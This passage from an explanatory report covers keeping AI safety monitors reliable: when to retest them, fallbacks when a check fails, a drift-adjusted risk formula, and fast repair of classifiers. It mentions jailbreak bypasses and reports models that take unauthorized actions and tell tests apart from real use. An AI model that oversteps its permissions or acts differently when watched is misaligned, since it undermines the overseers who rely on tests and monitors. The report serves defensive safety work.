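| Any change to the monitor, including its prompt, threshold or reply limit | The full test set, and whether every reply contains a valid score |
| A new version of the monitored model | The full test set with fresh verdicts, and a new search for weaknesses |
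| A new language, a new group of customers or an alarm about the scores | A labelled sample of current traffic |
| A successful bypass | The repaired monitor, related techniques and past records |
| An agreed number of permission changes | Each permission against a current need |
| A new tool for an agent | Every route by which the agent could now reach a forbidden machine |
| The end of a project | Whether its credentials still work |

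Developers already do some of this. OpenAI repeats old tests on new versions, known as regression testing, to check that Astra resists jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. It is also investing in using its models to continuously test isolation boundaries with simulated attacks. Anthropic now expects outside suppliers to verify that a test environment is secure before an evaluation begins, according to @IT.

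Tests can also become less informative over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. This is a particular problem for a monitor that reads a model's reasoning, because the model may reason more openly in a test. Some test cases should therefore look like ordinary work and pass through the live system, although a capable model may still recognise them.

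### What to do when a check fails

The company should choose the fallback before it needs one, because after a failed check there will be pressure to keep the service running. For the chatbot, the company could send all biology questions to a weaker model until the monitor works again. For the agent, it could cut the network connection and pause the task. The system should treat an empty or invalid reply from the monitor as a failed check and block the request.

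Eslamimehr's SAGE architecture builds such rules into each release. A signed record lists the tests, limits, approvals and expiry date on which the release depends. If no available response meets the risk limit, the system chooses the least dangerous one and leaves the limit where it is. Eslamimehr also gives a formula for the risk of a response when conditions may have shifted:

risk = (1 − ε) × expected harm + ε × worst possible harm,

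where ε is the declared allowance for a shift. Suppose harm is measured from 0 to 1, answering a certain kind of question has an expected harm of 0.001, the worst case is 1 and the limit is 0.005. With ε = 0 the model may answer. With ε = 0.01 the risk is about 0.011 and it may not. A company could add 0.001 to ε for every week since the last test. The model would then stop answering such questions after the fourth week, unless someone had tested the safeguards again. The values of ε would be a matter of judgement, but admitting more uncertainty could only make the system stricter.

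Companies have used similar fallbacks on a larger scale. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found signs of the break-ins. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how an internal model for long tasks failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests, began monitoring whole task histories, and then restored limited access.

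Restarting after a pause also needs conditions. Without them, a pause could end because a deadline is near, whether or not the safeguard works. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that teams reassigned to security work had to meet exit criteria before they returned to their old roles. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back a large run until 28 August, by which time it had established new safety and security requirements.

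A fallback that waits for a person may be too slow. An agent that takes one action per second would take 9,000 actions in the two and a half hours OpenAI needed to stop its training run. Anthropic's newer classifier for test environments blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and then alerts a person. This classifier has the same weaknesses as other monitors, so it needs its own tests and expiry date.

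### Software can also improve

The comparison with ageing metal understates how easily software can be repaired. The owner of 1,000 worn cables has to replace them one by one, but a developer can correct a monitor and have every copy running the new version the same day. Safeguards can also improve over time, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is much more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol was.

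Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, show that some repairs take little work. They added a small program that estimates when a safety classifier is likely to be wrong and corrects its decisions. Across three classifiers and two sets of test data, the program caught up to 81% of the unsafe content that the classifier alone missed. It also detected all ten simulated attack campaigns, although each used a category of harm absent from the program's training, which is a fairly conspicuous change. Developers could correct most episodes of decline by updating the program without retraining the classifier, but they would still need some correctly labelled examples.

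Monitors can improve, which is a good reason not to assume that every one declines steadily, and not to retire one at a fixed age regardless of its test results. They still need to be retested after a repair, because a repair is also an update. Because OpenAI repeated its tests before releasing GPT-6.2, it found that the new models' resistance to jailbreaks had got worse and adjusted which requests they refuse.

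Fast repair helps only after someone notices the failure. If a company takes 72 days to discover a fault and one day to fix it, the fault lasts 73 days. Repairing it instantly would shorten that by one day, while a weekly check that reliably found the fault would shorten it by at least 65 days.
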